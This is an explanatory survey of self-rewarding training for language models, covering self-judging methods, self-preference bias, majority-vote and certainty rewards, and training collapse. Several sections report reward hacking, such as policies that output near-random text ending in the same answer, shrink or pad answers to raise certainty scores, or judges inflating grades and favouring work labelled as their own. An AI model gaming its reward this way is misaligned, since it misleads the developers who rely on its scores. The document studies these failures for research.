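Suppose answers A, B, C and D win 10, 7, 5 and 2 of the 24 verdicts. Their rewards are 0.42, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.08, and GRPO turns these into advantages of about +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. Each verdict also gets a reward of +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. If B beat C in three of their four comparisons, those three verdicts get +1 and the fourth gets −1. The optimiser updates the model on both the answers and the verdicts.

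The second reward measures consistency, which is only loosely related to accuracy. A model that always prefers the most confident answer, right or wrong, would give 24 consistent verdicts. All of them would earn +1, so their advantages would be zero and training would not correct the mistaken preference. Consistency training can remove random errors from a judge, but it cannot detect systematic ones.

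Even so, it helped on open-ended questions. In 48 training steps on three kinds of task, *SERL* raised Qwen3-8B's win rates over its starting version by an average of about ten points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate corrected for answer length rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for consistent verdicts, the win rate reached only 54.5%. It reached 54.0% when each pair was judged in only one order, because the judge came to favour the second answer. Ou and colleagues also limited length bias by counting a verdict only if the two answers differed in length by less than about 20%. Without this rule, summaries grew from about 600 to more than 1,000 tokens within a few steps.

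The study also ran the older self-rewarding loop on Qwen3-8B without the initial training on human examples. That loop scored 51.3%, slightly below the untrained model. Together with the judging scores of the Llama 2 models, this result suggests that the original method depended a good deal on its human grading data.

### Training the judging skill

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives the model a third task, judging its own judgments. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer 11 times. The method then selects the answer whose grades vary the most, such as one that receives 2 points in some gradings and 5 in others. The model compares that answer's gradings in pairs and picks the one in each pair that better follows the scoring rules. The best and worst gradings become a DPO pair that trains the judge, while the best and worst answers train the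 policy as before.

After four rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the same loop without judge training. The judge improved much less. Its agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers rose from 56.0% to 57.4%, a difference of two or three pairs. Without judge training, agreement fell to 53.0%, so the training may have done more to prevent decline than to improve the judge.

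Having the model compare gradings also biased it toward higher scores. When two gradings had different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* therefore trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

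Another way to train a judge is to create pairs in which the better answer is known in advance. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) have a model answer a user's instruction, then write a similar but different instruction and answer that one. If the user asked how to boil an egg, the second answer might explain how to poach one. The second answer is well written but is the worse answer to the original question. The judge compares each pair up to 15 times, and the researchers keep one explanation that led to the right verdict. They then train the next version of the judge on these explanations.

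Over five rounds, this training raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known labels. A judge trained on human preference data reached 85.6%. Most of the gain came from safety questions and difficult chat questions, with accuracy on the difficult chat questions rising from 58.9% to 84.2%. On reasoning questions, accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, while the judge trained on human data reached 86.7%.

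A likely reason is that the bad answer in each training pair responds to the wrong question. This teaches the judge to notice irrelevance, but most bad solutions to a maths problem address the right question and contain a mistake. A separate test in the paper fits this explanation. One round of training on GSM8K pairs, with wrong answers identified by checking them against the known solutions, raised accuracy on reasoning to 83.0% but did not change it on difficult chat questions.

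*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on existing answer pairs, using its own verdicts as labels. The judge compares each pair eight times, and the method averages the verdicts, counting a vote for the first answer as −1 and a vote for the second as +1. It then adds the average of the labels the pair received earlier in training. If five of the eight current verdicts favour the first answer, their average is −0.25. If two of three earlier labels favoured the second answer, their average is +0.33. The sum is positive, so the second answer remains preferred. Including the earlier labels prevents a brief shift in the judge's verdicts from changing the training label. The method also gives a small bonus to explanations that resemble the judge's other explanations for the same pair.

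Starting from Qwen3-8B, *ConsistRM* raised average accuracy on five judging benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%. Training on human labels gave 72.5%, and simple majority voting over the current verdicts gave 71.7%. Removing the memory lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. However, the experiment still used the human labels that the method is meant to replace. Before training, Liang and colleagues removed every pair on which all eight verdicts already matched the human label, which concentrated training on harder pairs.

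### Is checking easier than answering?

The main argument for self-judging is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, a point He and colleagues make about self-verification. If this holds when a language model does the checking, its verdicts contain information that its first attempts lack, and training on those verdicts can transfer that information to its answers.

Whether a model catches its own mistake depends on the kind of mistake. A model that makes an arithmetic slip may catch it on a second reading, because it knows arithmetic. A model that misunderstands the problem will probably misunderstand it in the same way when checking. Self-judging is also harder because the model sees only wrong answers that it found plausible enough to write. In Zhou's study, Qwen3-4B accepted about two-thirds of its own wrong answers.

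Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, measured how well small models separate good answers from bad ones in four areas. They asked each model whether an answer was suitable and used the probability of "Yes" as the answer's score. A model judged a pair correctly if it gave the better answer the higher score, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | Chat | Code | Maths | Safety |
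|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 62.1% | 67.2% | 98.2% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 59.6% | 73.9% | 55.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemma2-2B | 35.3% | 42.6% | 91.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.3% | 83.1% | 56.2% | 93.2% |

Safety was the most consistent area, which fits the success of *Constitutional AI*, as harmful content is often visible on the surface of an answer. The maths column is much harder to interpret. A 2B model is unlikely to check mathematics far better than a 7B model that scores higher in every other area. The high scores may come from superficial differences between the correct and incorrect solutions. With a grading prompt intended for another subject, Qwen2.5-7B's maths score fell from 56.2% to 21.5%, well below chance, so its preferences among solutions depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Models specialised in mathematics also judged worse than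 general models, so skill at solving problems didn't guarantee skill at checking them.

Garg and colleagues also tried the self-rewarding loop's five-point grading on the same pairs. Mistral-7B averaged 17.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 78.1% with the "Yes" probability. Much of the difference comes from ties, because small models often gave both answers the same grade.

A fairer test uses wrong answers that look like right ones. Both answers in each JudgeBench pair that Liang and colleagues used come from GPT-4o, so style does little to help a judge tell them apart. When a judge had to choose the better answer in both presentation orders to be counted as correct, Qwen3-4B was correct on 69.7% of RewardBench pairs but only 50.0% of JudgeBench pairs. Training with *ConsistRM* raised these scores to 74.2% and 56.1%. A 14B version of the trained judge reached 71.7% on JudgeBench.

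These tests use answers from other models, and none measures how often a model can check answers to questions it cannot answer itself. The closest evidence comes from Krumdick and colleagues, who found that every judge was much less accurate on questions it had answered wrongly. Self-judging therefore looks most promising where the model makes careless mistakes or where faults are easy to see, and weakest where it has learned something false.

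### Predicting an external judge's scores

Some self-judges learn from an external judge first. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained a model to write an answer and then predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give it. The scores run from 0 to 9 and cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, GRPO rewards both good answers and accurate predictions:

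reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (1 − error/9)²

Quality is the average of GPT-5.4's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores across all five attributes. An average error of one point makes the squared term 0.79, and an average error of four points makes it 0.31. In the second phase, the method replaces the predicted scores with GPT-5.4's actual scores and trains the model on those score tokens alone. This part of the loss excludes the answer's text, so the model can correct its predictions without learning to write differently.

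The full method used 160 different prompts over 15 cycles. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version that had only the first phase and used about 5,000 prompts. The table reports the squared term from the reward, which they call calibration. It equals 1 for perfect predictions.

| Test set and grader | Qwen3-4B-Base before training | First phase only, about 5,000 prompts | Both phases, 160 prompts |
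|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, GPT-5.4 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| WildBench, GPT-5.4 | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |
| HelpSteer2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.585 | 0.621 | 0.670 |

On HelpSteer2, the improvement reduced the typical error from about 1.8 points to about 1.3. Predictions also became more accurate when judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in training, so the model learned more than one judge's scoring patterns. The methods ranked in the same order on an 8B Llama model.

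Zhang and colleagues conclude that the base model already had most of the ability to judge its own answers and that training only brought it out. The scores before training support this only in part, because most of the judge's scores lie in the middle of the scale, and a model that predicted a typical score for every answer could also keep its average error fairly low. Such a model would be least accurate for very good and very bad answers, as the base model was. The full method largely removed this weakness, which is better evidence of real self-assessment. Each result comes from a single training run, and every grader was a language model.

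The approach is a hybrid, because an external judge supplies all the labels during training and the policy can estimate its own scores afterwards. Those estimates repeat the judge's mistakes, so if GPT-5.4 gives high scores to a certain kind of wrong answer, a policy that accurately predicts the judge's scores will too.

### Self-preference

The simplest way to measure a judge's bias toward its own answers is to compare its average score for them with its average score for other models' answers. However, a strong model's answers may actually be better. If a judge rates its own answers one point above the rest, and all the other judges also rate that model's answers one point above the rest, the gap reflects quality.

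Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the two with a task in which the models wrote no text for the judges to recognise. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. A statistical model estimated how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were, then measured any remaining advantage that judges gave their own selections.

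In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. Across all ten judges, the adjusted advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.18 points, and it fell to 0.003 after excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. A different analysis that kept all ten also found no significant self-preference on average, but the judges varied widely, so some may favour their own work while others mark it down.

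The second experiment changed only the stated authorship. For each judge, Chae and colleagues matched 40 of its own selections with 40 equally rated selections from other models. They presented each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with the other label. The true author made no measurable difference.

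The table shows how six of the judges behaved. The last two columns give the change from the score each judge gave without any label.

| Judge | Own minus others' selections, no label | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
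| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten judges gave higher scores to anything labelled "your own" than they did under the alternative label. This included Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which gave their own selections lower scores when the author was not identified. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "your own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the scores for feasibility. Chae and colleagues did not test questions with a checkable answer, where the label may influence a judge less.

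The finding doesn't rule out self-preference in ordinary text, because the story task removed cues such as how predictable the text is. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour text from their own model family partly because it is more predictable to them.

In a self-rewarding loop, the policy writes every answer in the group, so a uniform bonus for its own work would cancel out when those answers are compared. The bonus matters if the judge must decide whether an answer is good enough to accept, or if the policy's answers compete with answers from people or other models. It can also push scores towards the top of a five-point scale and create ties. Developers can avoid the part of the bonus caused by authorship labels by leaving those labels out of the grading prompt.

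## How a model labels answers by agreement and confidence

Majority voting and certainty rewards label answers without a grading prompt. For a few hundred steps, these labels can improve a policy on mathematics almost as fast as gold labels do. If training continues, the policy often collapses, and its accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising.

### The majority-vote reward

The majority-vote reward for sample i is

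r_i = 1 if sample i ends in the most frequent answer, and 0 otherwise

In the eight-sample example, the correct answer is 15 but four samples end in 12. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO computes these advantages:

| Final answer | Number of samples | Advantage with gold labels | Majority-vote reward | Advantage with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | +1.73 | 0 | −1 |
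| 12 | 4 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

The update makes 12 more likely and penalises the correct answer, 15, as much as 9 and 7, even though the policy wrote 15 twice as often as either. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding everything except the winning answer, since on hard problems the correct answer is often not the most frequent one.

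*TTRL* argued for this reward in April 2025. It trains a policy on a benchmark's questions without their answers, then tests it on the same questions. The policy samples 64 answers per question for the vote, and GRPO trains on 32 of them. The table shows the average accuracy of a single answer before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

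| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended thinking | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The gains in mathematics are large, especially for the Qwen models, but smaller on harder questions. When *TTRL* trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

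A policy that learns from votes can become more accurate than the votes it started with. He and colleagues compared the two for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vote over 1,024 samples from the untrained model was right on 50.8% of problems, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. (They say the test was AIME 2024, but the trained score matches the one *TTRL* reports for AMC.) The most frequent answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on some problems during training.

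*TTRL* also found that a wrong vote can still produce mostly correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards matched the gold rewards. The wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of the samples, and most of the others correctly received a reward of 0. In the eight-sample example, by contrast, the wrong answers agree with one another, so only the rewards for 9 and 7 are correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when training on such votes can replace training on gold labels.

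### Certainty rewards

Let p_t(v) be the probability that the policy gives token v at position t, V the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and T the length of the answer. Three common rewards are

self-certainty = (1/T) Σ_t [ −log V − (1/V) Σ_v log p_t(v) ]

token-entropy reward = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

sequence probability = p_1(y_1) × p_2(y_2) × … × p_T(y_T)

where y_t is the token the policy actually wrote. Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from uniform, which would give every token the same probability. The token-entropy reward is the average entropy with a minus sign, so it is highest when the policy has little doubt about the next token. Sequence probability depends only on the tokens in the answer and ignores how the policy spread the remaining probability.

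Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gets a self-certainty of 0.43 and a token-entropy reward of −0.94 for that position. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it gets 0.12 and −1.28. Both rewards are higher for the first distribution, whichever token is correct.

The formulas also reward brevity and padding, which are unrelated to confidence in the solution. Sequence probability favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.35 and a fifty-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.005. A related reward, trajectory-level entropy, removes this advantage by averaging the log-probabilities of the written tokens, but padding can raise the average. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have an average log-probability of −0.69. If the policy adds 90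 repetitions of a word at 0.99 each, the average rises to −0.08.

Essays, advice and summaries have no final answer to vote on. Programs and written proofs are also hard to vote on, because two correct solutions may have little text in common. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) left voting out of its experiments on code because it is hard to tell whether two programs are equivalent without running them. Some methods group answers by meaning before counting them, and others pool votes from several models. Certainty rewards are easier to use for these tasks.

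### Why training on these rewards sharpens the policy

He and colleagues derive the effect of majority voting from a standard objective in reinforcement learning. The optimiser looks for a new policy π that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_k)

Here π_k is the current policy, KL measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy for a fixed reward multiplies the probability of each answer y by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With majority voting, the multiplier is e^(1/β) for samples that end in the majority answer and 1 for the rest. If the policy currently gives the majority answer with probability p, its new probability is

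p_new = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose a policy answers 12 with probability 0.40 and 15, the correct answer, with probability 0.25. With β = 1, the probability of 12 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds, while the probability of 15 falls to 0.03. With gold labels, the same formula would raise the probability of 15 to 0.87 over the same three rounds. Sharpening therefore helps if the most likely answer at the start is correct and does harm if it is wrong.

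The repetition depends on measuring KL from the latest policy each round. If KL were always measured from the original policy and the label stayed the same, the best possible share would remain 0.64. In practice, training also takes only one gradient step per round, which covers part of the distance to the best policy.

He and colleagues use this formula to prove that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1, assuming that the majority answer for a prompt never changes and that each update makes real progress toward the best policy. The remaining probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, which is e^(−1/β) if every update reaches the optimum. The policy can still write different solutions, with the same relative probabilities as before, but they all end in the same answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result, including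 the warning that reward hacking follows when the most likely answer is wrong.

To test the theorem, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers' shares rose from 7–15% initially to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps, and no majority answer changed. For certainty rewards, they sketch a similar argument but don't give a full proof. Self-certainty needs separate treatment because a more likely answer doesn't always get a higher reward than a less likely one.

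The theorem assumes a fixed majority. If this held for every training problem, the policy would end with exactly the accuracy of its initial votes, but the *TTRL* policies exceeded that accuracy and collapsed policies fall far below it. In one collapsed run in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to different science problems and earned the full reward each time. For a question about dissolving sucrose, it worked out the correct mass of 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. The initial majority answer is very unlikely to have been 0 for all these problems. The theorem doesn't cover how training on many problems can spread an answer or a habit from one problem to another.

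Majority voting also does not establish in advance whether the majority answer is correct. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* said the lack of a formal framework for determining when such labels are reliable still hindered the design of better methods.

### A guarantee about confidence

The result in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems more optimistic. The paper studies a loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it. In each round, the policy writes pairs of answers, and a DPO-style loss trains it on the difference between their rewards. The theory therefore describes a certainty reward rather than the method of Yuan and colleagues, whose self-rewarding models graded their answers through a prompt.

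Its central quantity is the condition number κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the policy's most likely answer. If the most likely answer to every prompt has probability 0.5, κ is 2. An answer here means the full text, so κ can be very large. If the most likely answer to every prompt is 100 tokens long and each token has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability of about 0.000027 and κ is about 38,000.

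Fu and colleagues first show that a single round can fail. On the hardest cases, after training on n pairs, the share of prompts on which the favourite answer still has a probability of at most one half is at least of the order of √(κ₀ log|Π| / n). Here κ₀ is the initial condition number and |Π| the number of policies the method can choose from. For T rounds, they prove an upper bound on the share of prompts where the favourite's probability is still no more than 1 − δ. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is

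(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The constant c is the lowest probability of any favourite answer in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its closest rival. Both must be above zero. The result also requires the available policies to include the ideal policy for the objective. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

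The formula supports a weaker conclusion, that many rounds can reduce the bound by at most half compared with one round. This is because c also covers the initial model, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c and the second term never exceeds the first. More importantly, the guarantee is only about the policy's confidence in its own favourite answer. A policy that has learned to answer 12 with near certainty satisfies it. The guarantee is compatible with He and colleagues' theorem, and neither result shows that training will make answers more accurate.

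### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) showed how majority-vote training could go wrong in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, which appeared a month after *TTRL*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other competition problems. On two of the sets, its best scores matched those from training with gold labels. On the third, the 17,398 harder problems of DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with gold labels. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final performance reached with gold labels, and then fell sharply.

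The fall coincided with a sudden rise in the majority-vote reward. By then the policy was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every prompt. This maximizes the reward, because samples that end in the same answer always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar sharp declines with three other Qwen models trained on the MATH problems.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies for the collapse. The first was to stop training early, and gold labels for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find a good stopping point. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, those on which the untrained model's samples agreed most. This greatly delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of gold-label training on the full set. The third was to take all the votes from the untrained model and keep those labels fixed, which made training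 much more stable and worked about as well as fresh votes. With fixed labels, a policy gains little by answering 0 to everything, because its agreement no longer affects the labels.

He et al. tested how general the collapse is. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k with GRPO and eight samples per problem, using either gold labels or majority votes. Early on, the two versions performed about equally well, and majority voting was sometimes ahead. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising, but its agreement with the gold rewards and the model's accuracy on three competition tests both fell.

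They then varied four settings to see whether better tuning would prevent the collapse. Updating the policy many times on the same batch of samples was the most harmful, and in the extreme case the policy collapsed within 20 steps. Larger votes also led to earlier collapse. The policy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted through the whole pass over the data. A larger vote identifies the policy's most likely answer more accurately, so training pushes the policy toward that answer more consistently. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the policy still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes over the data.

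Five self-labels failed in three different ways:

| Reward | What happened during training | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, self-certainty | accuracy declined slowly | the reward has no simple shortcut through length or repetition |
| Sequence probability | answers became very short | every additional token lowers the product |
| Token entropy, trajectory-level entropy | answers filled with repetition | predictable tokens raise the average |

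The last two failures follow from the formulas and might be easier to fix than the first. For example, dividing by length would remove sequence probability's bias toward short answers, but this averaging has its own problem, as the padding example shows.

The choice of model also made a large difference. On DAPO-17k, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that DeepSeek had trained on worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run. Larger models weren't safer, as Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7B version.

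### Training on a few problems

To study sharpening, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In two cases a wrong answer became correct, and in one a correct answer became wrong. In the two cases that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's initially preferred answer was wrong.

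Training on a wrong answer to one problem could still help with another. For six problems whose highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, each training run corrected wrong answers to two other problems. But the policy had also improved on those two problems when it trained on them directly, so it was probably already close to solving them. This is therefore weak evidence of a general benefit.

The number of training problems had a clearer effect. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps each. The policy reached agreement without losing accuracy when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. Repeating the runs for the smaller subsets with three random seeds gave the same pattern. By the end of training, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512. The policy can learn a separate answer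 for each problem when there are few, but a shared habit, such as always giving the same answer, may be easier to learn when there are many.

This helps explain the success of *TTRL*, which trains on small benchmarks. Shafayat et al. also saw no loss of accuracy when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. He et al. got the same result with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and that training also improved accuracy on AIME 2024.

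Training on a small set can be stable even when the labels are wrong. In another test, He and colleagues selected 32 DAPO problems on which the untrained policy's vote was wrong and the wrong answer had more than 40% of the samples. After 100 steps, the vote was still wrong on all 32, but the policy had improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. This improvement is hard to explain if training only amplifies initial answers. It suggests that the policy also learned something more general, such as how to present or complete a solution.

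### Collapse as a measure of the model

Because some models collapse much sooner than others, He and colleagues propose using the timing of collapse to choose a model for further training. Their Model Collapse Step is the first training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the gold rewards. They measured it for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families and compared it with how much each model gained on AIME 2024 from a full pass of training on gold labels. Models that collapsed later gained more. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between a model's accuracy with 256 attempts and with one.

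To save time, the researchers used settings that speed up collapse, and the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Measuring this took about 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with gold labels.

He and colleagues also say the measure requires no gold labels, but they define it by comparing the rewards with gold rewards. A developer could perhaps look for a sudden jump in agreement instead, but they did not test this. Seven models from three families are also a small sample for a general rule. The measure looks useful for choosing between models when developers have some gold labels, and less so when they have none.

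### Self-verification on an arithmetic puzzle

He et al. also compared a certainty reward with self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, using either the model's own true-or-false verdicts, trajectory-level entropy, or gold labels as the reward, and tested them on another 1,000.

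Both models became much more accurate with self-verification than with the entropy reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them. They then recovered, and the share of correct rewards stayed above one half, while the policy's true success rate continued to rise. He et al. take the recovery as a sign that self-verification resists reward hacking. But it could have a simpler explanation, because if a judge accepts nearly everything, its verdicts become more accurate whenever the policy solves more puzzles. The rising success rate is better evidence because it comes from gold labels.

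The 1.7B base model learned with a prompt that set out each check and told it not to look for its own solution, but did not learn with a shorter prompt. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, starting above 60% accuracy and finishing above 80%. Countdown is a favourable test because most tasks that need a self-label have no check this simple.

### Certainty rewards on code

Jin and colleagues tested whether certainty rewards work for programming by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on 6,753 competition problems. One version got its rewards from running its programs against tests, and the others used four certainty rewards. They evaluated the versions on LiveCodeBench v5, a collection of recent programming problems.

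The certainty rewards did well at first. Token entropy reached 16.6% after 30 steps and trajectory-level entropy 15.1% after 50, while training with real tests reached 15.4% after 100. But the gains did not last, and self-certainty fell from a peak of 15.2% to 9.3% by step 200. The early peaks also somewhat overstate how well the method works in practice, because a developer needs gold labels to know when to stop training.

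By step 100, certainty rewards had shrunk the average answer from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 700–1,050, compared with 5,300 when the rewards came from tests. The policy had largely stopped reasoning before it wrote code. In some other runs, answers grew to nearly the 8,192-token limit and their text barely varied. Training also made the policy more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, so its confidence became less useful for telling them apart.

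A short period of certainty training might still reduce the need for tests if developers switched to real ones before the collapse. Jin and colleagues tried this with self-certainty. Switching after 50 steps led to 15.1% accuracy, about the same as using tests from the start, but switching after 105 steps led to only 12.0%. The 50-step phase did no lasting harm but didn't improve the final result, so its only possible benefit is that fewer problems need tests.

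Small datasets offered less protection than they had in mathematics. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5, the policy declined more slowly, but answers still became much shorter around step 70. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy fell from 16% to 10%. Their dataset was larger than the 128-problem set that was safe in He and colleagues' experiments, and the reward and task also differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

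A comparison with random rewards raises doubts about the early gains. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with longer answers and other models:

| Model and test | Rewards from tests | Best certainty reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 18.5% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.1% | 17.1% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 34.6% | 41.5% | not tested |
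| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 26.5% | 26.3% | not tested |

For the 1.5B model, random rewards did slightly better than any certainty reward. The 7B model did slightly better with certainty than with random rewards, but its random-reward score comes from a test with a longer answer limit, so the comparison is inexact. These two cases give little evidence that the policy learned anything useful about programming from its own confidence.

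Qwen3-4B is an exception. On LiveCodeBench v5, training it on self-certainty scored almost seven points higher than training it on real tests, and the advantage lasted until training ended at step 105. On the newer problems of v6, the two methods were level. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can learn from certainty without collapsing. Size alone can't be the reason, because the 7B model did not benefit in the same way. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from self-certainty, since there was no random-reward run for Qwen3-4B, and whether the gain would have lasted after step 105.

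## Why wrong self-labels can still train a model well

A majority vote adds no information about the problem it labels, because it only returns the answer the policy already gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more samples don't help. For example, if a problem has two possible answers and the policy gives the correct one with probability 0.3, a bound in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* implies that a vote over 65 samples is wrong at least 99.4% of the time.

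Even so, training on votes often brings most of the gain from gold labels. Wilson, Huang and Huang (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, October 2026) collect six comparisons from earlier papers in which the policy trained on its own current votes and on problems outside the test set. The votes produced 55% to 100% of the gain from gold labels, about 82% on average.

Training can also make the votes more accurate. *TTRL* training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, which could not happen if the vote on each problem affected only the model's answers to that problem.

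### One update for many prompts

GRPO computes a gradient, or direction in which to change the model's parameters, for each prompt. It then adds up the gradients across the batch and updates the parameters once. In the eight-sample example, the vote pushes the policy towards the wrong answer, 12. But if careful working is rewarded on most other prompts in the batch, the combined update can still make the correct answer, 15, more likely.

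Wilson, Huang and Huang measured how much of the change in a prompt's output comes from its own gradient. With 64 to 128 prompts in a batch, the share was 0.09–0.38% for two Qwen3 models and 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 64. These figures somewhat understate the gradient's contribution because the measure grows with the square of the change. In linear terms the shares are roughly 3–9%, which is still small.

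They also looked at 76 prompts from the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base where the policy had found the correct answer at least once but the vote was wrong. They estimated that updating on the batch with the voted labels would still raise the expected gold reward on 82% of these prompts. Nearly all the improvement came from the other prompts in the batch, which contributed almost exactly as much as they would have with gold labels.

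### Shrinkage and misdirection

A wrong label can weaken the batch update or turn it in another direction. Wilson, Huang and Huang separate the two effects by writing the majority-vote update as

G_vote = (1 − β) × G_gold + E

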